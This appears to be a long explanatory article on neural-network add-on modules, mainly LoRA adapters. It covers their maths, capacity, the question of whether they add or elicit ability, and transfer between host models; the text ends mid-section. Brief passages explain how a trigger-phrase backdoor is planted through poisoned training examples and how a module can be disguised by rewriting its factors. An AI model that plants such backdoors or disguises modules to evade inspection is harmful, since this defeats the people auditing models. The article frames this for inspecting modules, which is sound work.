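# Adapters and other add-on modules in neural networks: what they add and how to check what they contain

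## What is an add-on module and how does it attach to a network?

An add-on module is a small set of trained parameters attached to a larger neural network, called the host model, whose own parameters stay fixed. A company might use one language model as the host and switch between two modules, one that makes it write database queries and another that makes it summarise phone calls. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library for such modules, describes the general method as keeping the host's parameters fixed and searching for the small set of other parameters that gives the lowest error on the new data. That set is often well under 1% of the host's size, according to the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025).

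People share these modules online, and those who attach them often did not make them. The first step in finding out what a module adds is to learn where it enters the host network's computation.

### The host: matrices, layers and the residual stream

A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each output entry is a weighted sum of the input entries, and training adjusts the weights.

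Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions using query, key, value and output matrices. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Gemma-2-9B, the open Google model used in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (K, 2026), has 42 layers and a vector of 3,584 numbers at each token position.

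Both parts add their result to the vector that came in, instead of replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities for the next token. Because everything accumulates in one stream, a change made at layer 5 reaches every layer above it.

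### How training works, and what a backdoor is

Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned from a large body of general data. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Training a module uses the same methods but changes only the module's parameters.

The training signal usually takes one of three forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies inputs with the desired outputs, and each step raises the probability of those outputs, token by token. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can be as simple as whether the answer is correct, as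 in the mathematics experiments of *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of how well small modules train.

Any of these methods can also install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A trainer could add a few hundred examples in which an odd phrase precedes a harmful answer to many thousands of ordinary examples. If the training works as intended, the model behaves normally on every test that doesn't include the phrase.

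### Where each kind of module enters

Researchers developed most of the designs below between 2019 and 2023. The models and scores in those papers are long out of date, but the places where a module can attach to a transformer have not changed.

**Bottleneck adapters** sit inside the layers. In the design of Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, the adapter takes the vector h that attention or the feed-forward part has just produced and replaces it with

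h + W_up f(W_down h + b_down) + b_up

before it joins the residual stream. W_down shrinks h from d numbers to a much smaller m, f is a simple nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result back to d. The two b's are trained offsets. One adapter therefore costs 2md + d + m parameters, and each layer holds two of them. The weights start near zero, so at first the adapter passes h through almost untouched; when the starting values strayed too far from this, training could fail altogether. On nine language-understanding tasks with BERT, a Google model of 330 million parameters, the adapters averaged 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training parameters equal to 3.6% of the host for each task. Houlsby and colleagues also retrained some normalisation parameters and a final classification layer, so their module was really a small bundle of parts.

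An adapter's extra steps take time. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) timed a pass through GPT-2 medium on a single short input. It took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the adapter design. With 32 longer inputs at once, adapters added only 2 or 3% to the time. The delay is hard to avoid because the nonlinear function f can't be merged into a single matrix.

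**Soft prompts** are added before the first layer. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed extra vectors in front of the embedded text and trained only those. For an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 parameters per task. Prompts of 100 vectors matched full fine-tuning on this model but lagged on smaller ones. The vectors need not correspond to real words, and Lester and colleagues did not find the trained prompts interpretable, apart from traces of the answer labels they had used as starting values.

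A **prefix** is a set of trained vectors added at every layer, which all later positions can attend to as if they were earlier words. In *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the host did about as well as full fine-tuning at turning data tables into text, and somewhat worse at summarising news articles. Hu and colleagues pointed out that prompts and prefixes both use up input positions that text could otherwise fill.

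**Side networks** run next to the host. *Side-Tuning* (2019) trains a light second network and adds its output to that of the unchanged host. *LST* (Sung, Cho and Bansal, 2022) uses a ladder design, in which each layer of a narrow side network receives a blend of the side network's previous state and the host's activations at the matching depth. The side network makes the final prediction. Nothing flows back into the host, so its activations don't change. Training also takes less memory because the error signal doesn't have to travel back through the large network. The ladder design saved 69% of the memory that full fine-tuning needs, while other add-on methods saved 26%.

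**Projectors** connect two networks that were never trained together, typically an image encoder and a language model. LLaVA, the system in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplies the image encoder's features by one trained matrix to produce vectors of the same length as word embeddings. The language model receives these vectors as "additional prefix tokens" (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). Later versions replace the matrix with a small MLP. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes two training stages. First, the projector alone trains on captioned pictures while both networks stay frozen. Then the projector and the language model train together on questions about images. The second stage changes the language model's weights, so the projector is no longer an add-on to an unmodified network, and some of the system's ability to handle pictures may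 lie in those weights.

An **output head** turns the host's final vector into something other than a next token, such as a category or a numerical score. For classification, Houlsby and colleagues attached a single linear layer to the final vector of one special token. A head trained alone doesn't change the layers below it, so it can use only what the host has already computed.

The word "adapter" can be confusing because it has a broad and a narrow sense. *Adapters* uses it for a broad family of small, modular methods. In the narrow sense, an adapter is a module that changes the computation inside the host's layers. Bottleneck adapters and low-rank adapters (LoRA) fit this definition, but output heads do not. Thinking Machines calls LoRA the leading method of its kind.

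### How LoRA works

Take one weight matrix W in the host, with d_in columns and d_out rows. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Here r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. For an input x, the output becomes Wx + (α/r)B(Ax). A computes r weighted sums of the input, and each sum sets how much of one column of B is added to the output. The change is always a mixture of the same r columns, so the rank is the number of independent directions in which the LoRA can change that matrix's output. The term (α/r)BA is the weight difference, meaning the new weights minus the old ones.

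A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B hold 8 × 4,096 each, or 65,536 together, which is about 0.39% of the full matrix. According to *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024), LoRA matrices of this size can be enough to fine-tune a model of 7 billion parameters. The share for a whole model is often lower, because the LoRA may skip some matrices. K's rank-8 LoRA on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B had 8.9 million parameters, or 0.097% of the total. The count grows in proportion to the rank.

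Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the first forward pass is exactly that of the host. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient for each thin matrix always contains the other matrix as a factor. In the notation used here, which swaps the paper's A and B, B receives (α/r)DAᵀ and A receives (α/r)BᵀD, where D is the gradient that the full matrix would receive (a table of how the error responds to each weight) and ᵀ marks a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Because B starts at zero, the first training step changes only B, and A starts to change on the next. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

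The module multiplies BA by α/r. Dividing by r keeps early updates about the same size at every rank. Thinking Machines found the first stretch of the learning curve so similar across ranks that the team worried a bug was causing the rank setting to be ignored. Its experiments fixed α at 32, while K set α to twice the rank. Anyone inspecting a module needs α as well as A and B to know how strongly the module acts. At rank 8, BA is multiplied by 4 if α is 32 and by 2 if α is 16.

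A LoRA can be attached to any subset of the host's weight matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. With a fixed budget of 18 million parameters on GPT-3, they got better results by spreading the budget across more matrices. Rank 4 on both the query and value matrices gave 73.7% accuracy on a database-query task, while rank 8 on the query matrices alone gave 70.4%. Many later papers also adapted only attention, but a more recent comparison favors the feed-forward matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared a LoRA on the feed-forward matrices with one on the attention matrices at nearly equal parameter counts (0.24 and 0.25 billion), and the feed-forward version learned clearly better. Adapting the attention matrices as well brought no further gain. Thinking Machines recommends adapting all the matrices, so an inspector may have to look at every layer of the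 host.

The effects of these many small additions build on one another. K ran the same text through Gemma-2-9B with and without a rank-8 LoRA and measured the average length of the difference between the two residual streams. It was about 20 at layer 5 and about 345 at layer 38. K writes this difference as the adapter's own term, BAx. That is correct for a single matrix given the same input in both runs, but by layer 38 the inputs have changed, so the difference also includes the host model's response to earlier additions.

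Researchers have since proposed dozens of variations on LoRA. A study by He and colleagues compared 20 of them in more than 3,000 experiments and found that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matched or beat most. The learning rate mattered far more than the other settings.

### Merging a module into its host

The weight difference has the same shape as W, so an engineer can add it to W once, store the sum and discard the separate files. The merged network has the same size and speed as the host. Anyone who still has A and B can undo the merge by subtracting the same product. He and colleagues note that, contrary to popular belief, keeping the module separate adds some computation on every input. It also lets the operator swap modules, or apply different ones to different users' requests in the same batch.

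Merging also makes the change harder for an outsider to inspect. A separate LoRA is a small file that contains the whole change and nothing else. To isolate the change in a merged model, someone has to subtract the original host's weights, which requires knowing which host was used and having a copy. The difference may not be low-rank, either. In ReLoRA, a method He and colleagues describe, training repeatedly merges the current LoRA into the host and starts a new one. The sum of these low-rank matrices can have a rank as high as the total of their individual ranks.

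### A module small enough to check by hand

For example, a host matrix that acts on vectors of two numbers could have a rank-1 LoRA with α/r = 1, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1)ᵀ, a column with 0 above 1. The product BA has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0).

For the input x = (1, 0), A gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and B turns that into an addition of (0, 1) to the host's output. For x = (0, 1), A gives 0 and the module adds nothing. For x = (3, 5), it adds (0, 3). So A determines which direction of the input the module responds to, and B determines the direction in which it changes the output. At this size the module saves no storage, because A and B together hold four numbers, as many as the full matrix. A module saves storage only when its rank is small compared with the width of the matrix.

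A tester who tried only inputs along (0, 1) would conclude that this module does nothing. A backdoor in a real model works through many layers and nonlinear steps, and its trigger is a text pattern, but a tester who never tries the trigger can miss it in the same way.

The example also shows why the stored numbers need careful handling. Double B to (0, 2)ᵀ and halve A to (½, 0), and the product BA is what it was before. In general, for any invertible r by r matrix G,

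(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA.

At rank 1, G is a nonzero number, but at higher ranks it can mix the columns of B. For example, if a rank-2 module has columns b₁ and b₂ in B and rows a₁ and a₂ in A, then BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂. Replacing the second column with b₁ + b₂ and the first row with a₁ − a₂ gives b₁(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)a₂, which is the same sum. The module therefore behaves identically on every input, even though the second column of B has changed.

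At rank 8, G has 64 freely chosen entries for each matrix that the LoRA changes. Two files can therefore look unrelated but hold the same module, and anyone can disguise a known module in seconds by rewriting its factors, without changing its behaviour beyond rounding error. A single column of B also has no meaning on its own. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) warn that a program trained on the raw factors may learn arbitrary details of the factorisation instead of the update itself. Both they and Putterman and colleagues have built methods that account for this.

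### Why people use modules

Most of the appeal is practical. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the host, instead of the 35 terabytes needed for a hundred full copies. Memory use during training also fell, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the optimiser no longer has to store running statistics for the frozen weights. One server can hold a single host and many LoRAs in memory and answer requests for all of them together. Thinking Machines notes that this feature is now standard in common serving software.

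Small files are also easy to share. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) points to the growing number of ready-made LoRAs on Civitai, a site best known for image generation, and on Hugging Face, the main public hub for open models. Han and colleagues report that many shared LoRAs come with incomplete descriptions, few details of their training and no usable way to test them, so the weight file "may be the only reliable source of information".

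## Does a module add ability or draw out what the host already has?

Suppose a module raises its host's score on a mathematics test. The module may have added facts, such as formulas that were new to the host. It may have added a skill, meaning a procedure that works on fresh problems and that the host could not carry out before. Or the host could already solve such problems but seldom did, perhaps because its answers were too short, and the module made it do so more often. Researchers call this last case elicitation, and they call a skill latent if the host has it but rarely uses it.

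If a module only elicits a skill the host already has, nearly everything that produces the behaviour is in the host's weights. Someone who understood the module's file perfectly would still learn very little about how the behaviour works.

Facts are the easiest additions to test for. A trainer can plant random codes in the training data, and if the model later outputs them, they must have come from the module. Ordinary facts are harder to test because the host may already contain them. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) counts a fact as new when the host gets the question wrong, but a model can fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another.

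To show that a module added a whole field of knowledge or skill, researchers must control what the host saw in training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter host on 16 billion tokens of general text that excluded virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then trained a separate LoRA on each subject, using about 40 million tokens for each. With the right LoRA attached, the host predicted text on that subject about as well as a model trained on it from the start. So a module can add something its host lacked. However, the study measured text prediction, which mixes knowledge of vocabulary and facts with skill in using them.

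If a module draws out an ability the host already has, the host may succeed without it in a few of many attempts, or once somebody rewords the prompt. A suppressed ability also tends to come back quickly. Roland and colleagues tried to erase the same subjects from a finished model with MaxEnt, a method that trains the model to make uncertain predictions on the unwanted text. Fine-tuning on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, undid most of the erasure. The same fine-tuning improved hosts that had never been trained on those subjects much less.

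### How much a module can store

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much LoRAs can store by training them on sequences with no pattern to learn. Each sequence held 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The better a model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits a compression program needs to encode it using those predictions. If 100 bits are enough, training must have stored the other 604. Tan and colleagues enlarged the training set until the total number of stored bits stopped growing.

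On a host with only 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained parameter, a rank-16 LoRA stored 3.40, and a rank-1 LoRA stored 2.39. Rank-1 LoRAs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba, reached 2.53 and were still improving. A rank-16 LoRA on a host with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At a cautious 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data, enough for a list of passwords or the text of several books.

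The host's knowledge contributed almost nothing to this storage. Tan and colleagues attached the same rank-16 LoRA to a host with random weights, and at first it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained host. This was because the random host's output scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. Once the researchers let training adjust a single number that multiplied those scores, the LoRA stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random host and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

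Researchers disagree about which rank uses its parameters most efficiently. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also finds that capacity grows with rank and eventually runs out, but it reports that low ranks can be more efficient per parameter. Tan and colleagues found the reverse. One study used knowledge-like material and the other used random tokens, so both may be right for the data they used.

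Whether training fills a module's capacity depends on the method. Tan and colleagues planted secrets, such as a two-digit code for a fictitious user, and trained the same rank-4 LoRA in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in eight-digit ones. The other method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It stored none of the bits because the model almost never produced a secret by chance, so the grader rarely had a correct answer to reward.

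### When LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning

To test how often a module runs out of capacity in ordinary use, Thinking Machines trained LoRAs of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including one mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the feed-forward blocks run for each token. The supervised data were Tulu3, an instruction-following collection, and part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of written-out reasoning. Each run made one pass through the data. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so the team searched for the best rate separately in every condition, which many earlier comparisons had done less carefully.

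High-rank LoRAs and full fine-tuning improved at the same pace, with prediction error falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank LoRAs kept up at first but then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. Thinking Machines gives no general figure for when this happens. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for customers, saw ranks 1 and 4 fall behind at 30,000 examples when writing clinical notes, while ranks 8 and above kept up.

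A rough calculation gives about the same limit. A language model's loss on text is typically around 1 bit per token, so 30,000 examples with 1,000 output tokens each contain at most about 30 million bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-4 LoRA would hold 24 million bits and a rank-8 LoRA 48 million. The agreement is partly luck, since Baseten's host may have been a different size and a module can learn from its data without memorising it.

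LoRA had two weaknesses that did not come from limited capacity. First, on a set of 10,000 examples, large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. Second, the weakness of attention-only LoRAs, already described, also appeared with very little data, in the mixture-of-experts model and under reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines suggests that early learning in fine-tuning depends mostly on the layers with the most parameters, so a LoRA that skips them starts out learning differently.

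In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH, rank-1 LoRAs on Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The team chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. A larger run on Qwen3-8B gave nearly identical learning curves at every size of LoRA, and both the LoRAs and the fully fine-tuned model learned to backtrack and check their own work.

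### The information estimate

Thinking Machines had expected this result from a count of bits. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each. If each answer teaches the model one bit, namely whether it was right, then the whole run supplies

10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits.

A rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has almost ten times as many parameters as that. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store nearly twenty times as much information as it needs to. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, gives 10,400 steps × 32 questions × 16 answers, or about 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce that training too.

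The figure of one bit comes from how the simplest algorithms of this kind work. The update from one answer is S × Adv, where S is the change in the weights that would make that answer more likely and Adv, the advantage, is how far the answer's reward lies above or below the average. S depends only on the model and the text it produced, so all the information in the update about how answers are graded comes from Adv. If Adv can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, which is one bit when B = 2.

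The estimate assumes a single reward at the end of each answer and an algorithm that learns only from the advantage. An algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings could take in far more information. One bit per answer is also an upper limit, since a model that never gets a reward learns nothing, however many answers it produces. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from very long training on artificial data.

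The count of one bit per answer covers only information about the grader, so it doesn't cap what ends up in the module. S contains the full text of the answer, and when the host already gets most sums right, each correct answer is sampled and reinforced many times. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, GRPO stored about 57 bits of detail from its 2,000 training sums, compared with 193 for supervised fine-tuning at equal accuracy.

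Training reinforces only answers that the model itself generates, which suggests elicitation. But each update changes the model, so an answer sampled at step 5,000 comes from a model that 4,999 updates have already altered. Many small changes could add up to behaviour that the original host would almost never have produced.

### Where small modules fall short

The limits appear with large amounts of supervised data. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Dan Biderman and colleagues (2024), reported that LoRA trailed full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines accepts that this happens when the dataset is similar in scale to those used for pretraining. For *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 1.2 million examples with written-out reasoning from a larger model and tested them on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics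 competition.

| Host | Untrained | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10% | 56% | 61% |
| 3 billion parameters | 9% | 18% | 51% |

The LoRA recovered most of the gain on the larger host but only about a fifth on the smaller one. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the shortfall to capacity, optimisation or both. Optimisation may well be a cause, because their learning rate for LoRA was only two and a half times the one for full fine-tuning, and the batch sizes also differed.

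Adding capacity to an adapter can also reduce accuracy. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 hard mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, with some penalties for malformed ones. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128, compared with 77.3% for full fine-tuning. The failure at high ranks recurred in a second run with a different random seed, and larger batches made it start at lower ranks.

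A lack of capacity can't explain this collapse, because a rank-128 LoRA can make any change that a rank-1 LoRA can by leaving the other 127 directions at zero. The fault must therefore lie in the training. Kazakov and Javat used one training recipe for all ranks and concede that tuning each rank separately might move the boundary. Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate at each rank and saw no such collapse at rank 128 on the same host.

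They also compared the structure of the changes. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The effective rank estimates how many directions carry most of the change. It equals the ordinary rank when all the strengths are equal and is lower when a few dominate. For LoRAs of rank 8, 64 and 256, the average effective ranks were 4.7, 13.8 and 18.0, so the largest LoRA barely used most of its directions. Full fine-tuning could have used thousands of directions, but its effective rank was well below that of DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the length and direction of each weight column separately. Effective rank doesn't predict success, though, since the collapsed rank-256 LoRA had a higher value than the working rank-64 one.

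Some of the losses that researchers reported in 2026 come from the training data. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on solutions written by a much stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen's score on OJBench, a test of competitive programming, fell from 18.75% to 8.73%. They traced much of the drop to differences in the two models' writing styles. When Qwen wrote the connecting phrases in the training solutions ("Okay, let's see") and GPT-OSS-120B wrote only the problem-solving parts, the score rose to 25.43%. This explanation applies whether the trainer uses a LoRA or changes every weight, and it shows that a lower score after training doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the skill.

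A model that scores worse after training may have lost an ability or may only have stopped showing it. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, the 7-billion-parameter model of Bondarenko and colleagues fell from 83% to 60% after reasoning training with a LoRA, and to 58% with full fine-tuning. Its ability to write code may be intact, because the test expects a direct answer and allowed only 1,024 tokens, so a model that has learned to reason at length may run out of space before it finishes the program. If the LoRA has not been merged, the user can also detach it to get the original model back.

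Milder training does less harm. Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, trained a rank-32 LoRA to sort 200,000 financial headlines into event types, and the host's general test scores stayed close to their original levels. They kept only the runs that beat the original host on every test, which favoured this result. Adding a larger model's written reasoning to the training data did not improve the sorting.

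### What thirteen parameters can and can't show

The most striking evidence for elicitation comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA on a large model has millions of parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, gets below this by building each change out of the host's own matrix:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the strongest directions of W, usually just two, and their strengths. Each P is a fixed random matrix that mixes these directions. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the layers can share.

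Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 reached 83%. The numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, enough to store about thirty of the two-digit secrets that Tan and colleagues planted. A method for solving word problems can't fit in that space, so the ability must come from the host. Morris and colleagues suggest that the host already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance toward longer answers.

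Their own figures strengthen the case, though they don't mention this. In a second set of experiments, which took its baseline scores and evaluation method from an earlier project, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Much of the original 15-point gain may therefore reflect how the tester posed the questions and read the answers. The gain left to explain is larger on harder tests. Across six benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning.

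*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also concludes that the host already had the necessary reasoning patterns. On GSM8K and a subset of MATH, a rank-32 LoRA on the original host's attention matrices matched the accuracy of models that had gone through reinforcement learning. The LoRA had under 0.5% as many parameters as the host.

This is good evidence that the skill was latent, but it isn't proof. A small file shows that the change was small, not that the host could have done the task without it. The host might contain all the parts of a skill but not combine them under any prompt until a module adds a few well-placed numbers. Whether to call that skill latent or new is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction matters for safety testing because testers who only prompt the host would never see the skill.

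The inference is even weaker for ordinary LoRAs, which are thousands of times larger than TinyLoRA. Tan and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hananel Hazan and colleagues, who found that LoRAs on frozen random networks, which have no skills to elicit, recover most of the accuracy of full training. The LoRAs that taught virology to a host that had not been trained on it are similar evidence from a realistic model.

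Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same score, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, a tiny module may be bringing out remembered solutions more than a general ability to reason. Kazakov and Javat found an even larger difference between hosts. On the hard problems where Qwen3-8B passed 79%, no adapter they tried got Llama-3.1-8B above 4%. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to build on, though the two models differ in too many ways to say what Llama lacked.

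A more direct test is to sample the untrained host many times and check whether any of its answers are right. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning in this area mostly makes the host's existing answers more likely. The test works badly when answers are short, because guesses can be right by luck. The model produced 1,536 answers for each of the two-digit secrets that appeared most often in training and matched the code at most 10 times, while random guessing among 100 codes would have matched about 15 times. Lucky guesses are not a concern for long proofs or programs, but a skill that shows up once in a million attempts will look absent.

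### Training an ability into a removable part

Some researchers avoid the problem by deciding in advance where in the network an ability will be learned. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that lets the trainer choose which parts of the network may learn from which data. Deleting a part should then delete what it learned. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) refined the method by letting the error signal pass through the whole network as usual and then discarding the updates that sensitive text would have made to the general weights.

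Roland and colleagues carried this further with GRAM, which adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer before pretraining begins. Text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. They scored what remained after deletion by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the subject equally well, so a lower score means more thorough removal. When every document was labelled by subject, GRAM did about as well as leaving the subject's text out of training or confining it to a LoRA. When half the labels were missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects, while both alternatives scored 0.85. In the other models, unlabelled virology text had updated the general weights. Roland and colleagues suspect that GRAM's virology module absorbed much of this text, because it had already specialised in similar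 text.

Deleting an ordinary LoRA gives no comparable assurance that a skill is gone. If the LoRA only elicited the skill, the host still has it, and another small module or even a better prompt could bring it out again.

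## Can a module be moved to another host or combined with others?

Each pair of thin matrices in a LoRA file fits a specific matrix in a specific host. When a company replaces the host with a newer model, the LoRA's owner can attach it to the new model unchanged, translate it, or train a substitute. Attaching two modules to one host raises similar problems, because each module changes the network that the other was trained on.

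### Why a LoRA belongs to one host

The first obstacle is shape, because A and B must match the size of the matrix they modify. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two generations of small Qwen models. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, all with ordinary attention. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, and 18 of them use a different kind of attention without the same query, key and value matrices, so much of a LoRA made for the older model has no corresponding matrix to modify in the newer one.

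The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may also change. Those two models have vocabularies of 151,936 and 248,320 tokens, numbered differently. A module that alters the embeddings depends directly on this numbering. Other modules may receive the same sentence split into different tokens.

Even when shapes and tokens match, two hosts can represent the same thing in different directions. If someone shuffled the entries of a host's residual stream and rearranged every weight matrix to match, the network would give the same answers, but a LoRA made for the original would read and write the wrong entries. Nothing makes separately trained networks use the same arrangement. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GRAFT* that a LoRA's contribution depends on the activations it receives from the host.

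Further training of the same host moves these directions less, but still enough to make a module less accurate. Chen and colleagues tested LoRAs trained on how 19 people tag films. The LoRAs chose the right tag 58.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B, but 51.6% of the time on a later release with the same layers and vocabulary, where 23% of the previously right answers became wrong. A general tagging LoRA trained for the new release scored 44.5%, so the copied LoRAs kept about half of their advantage over it.

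### Carrying a module across

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, also tried reusing a LoRA unchanged. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, shopping reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, and attached the original LoRA after each stage. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the LoRA always did worse than on the original host but better than no LoRA. The best of the four results came after the last stage, so the damage didn't simply build up.

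Their method mixes the old LoRA with a low-rank version of the host's own change, then continues training. It is unrelated to the merge-and-restart ReLoRA that He and colleagues describe. The mixing weights strongly affect accuracy. On 20News, a test of sorting posts by topic, accuracy was 35.6% with both weights set to 1, and 77.2% with weights of 0.6 for the host's change and 1.9 for the LoRA.

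**Mapping the weights** is meant to require no training. In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) take the strongest directions of corresponding weight matrices in both hosts, fit linear maps to align them, and project the LoRA's weight difference onto the aligned directions. They report an average relative gain of 0.85% over the new host alone, close to the 0.98% from LoRAs trained on that host. However, the sixteen results they list average about 0.67% for the transferred LoRAs and 1.32% for the trained ones. Two results account for most of the transferred gain, and the other fourteen are below 1%. One model went from 81.29% to 81.30%. A LoRA that did nothing would give much the same results, so this is weak evidence that the LoRA's effect transferred.

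A mapped LoRA can also make its new host less accurate. Chen and colleagues used another published mapping, LoRASuite, to move film-tagging LoRAs from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to its Phi-4-mini. The new host's accuracy was 8.9% with the mapped LoRAs and 26.3% with no module. They rebuilt LoRASuite from its equations because the released code didn't support these models, so their version may not be a fair test of the method.

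**Mapping the activations** uses some data. Dinh and colleagues ran the same text through Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also accepts images, and recorded the vectors entering each group of matrices. They then fitted a matrix M so that, for an activation x in the new host, Mx approximates the old host's activation at the same token. Replacing the LoRA's matrix A with AM therefore gives A roughly the inputs it was trained on. The method requires the two hosts to share a tokenizer and have layers that correspond one to one.

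They trained the mapped LoRAs on ten new text tasks, so the result measures how useful the LoRAs are as a starting point more than how well they work when moved without further training. Average accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for LoRAs that started from random numbers. In one of the four task orders, they tried the old LoRAs without M, which lowered accuracy by 0.66 points.

**Retraining on the old model's answers**, called distillation, is the most reliable of these methods. In the system of Chen and colleagues, the phone runs the old host with its personal LoRA on stored film descriptions, typically about 83 per user, and records a probability for each of 15 tags. It then unloads the old host, loads the new one and trains a new LoRA, which starts as a copy of the general tagging LoRA, to give the same probabilities. Comparing tags instead of tokens avoids the mismatch in vocabularies.

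| Change of host | Old host, personal LoRA | New host, general LoRA | New host, trained on old model's answers | New host, trained on user's own tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
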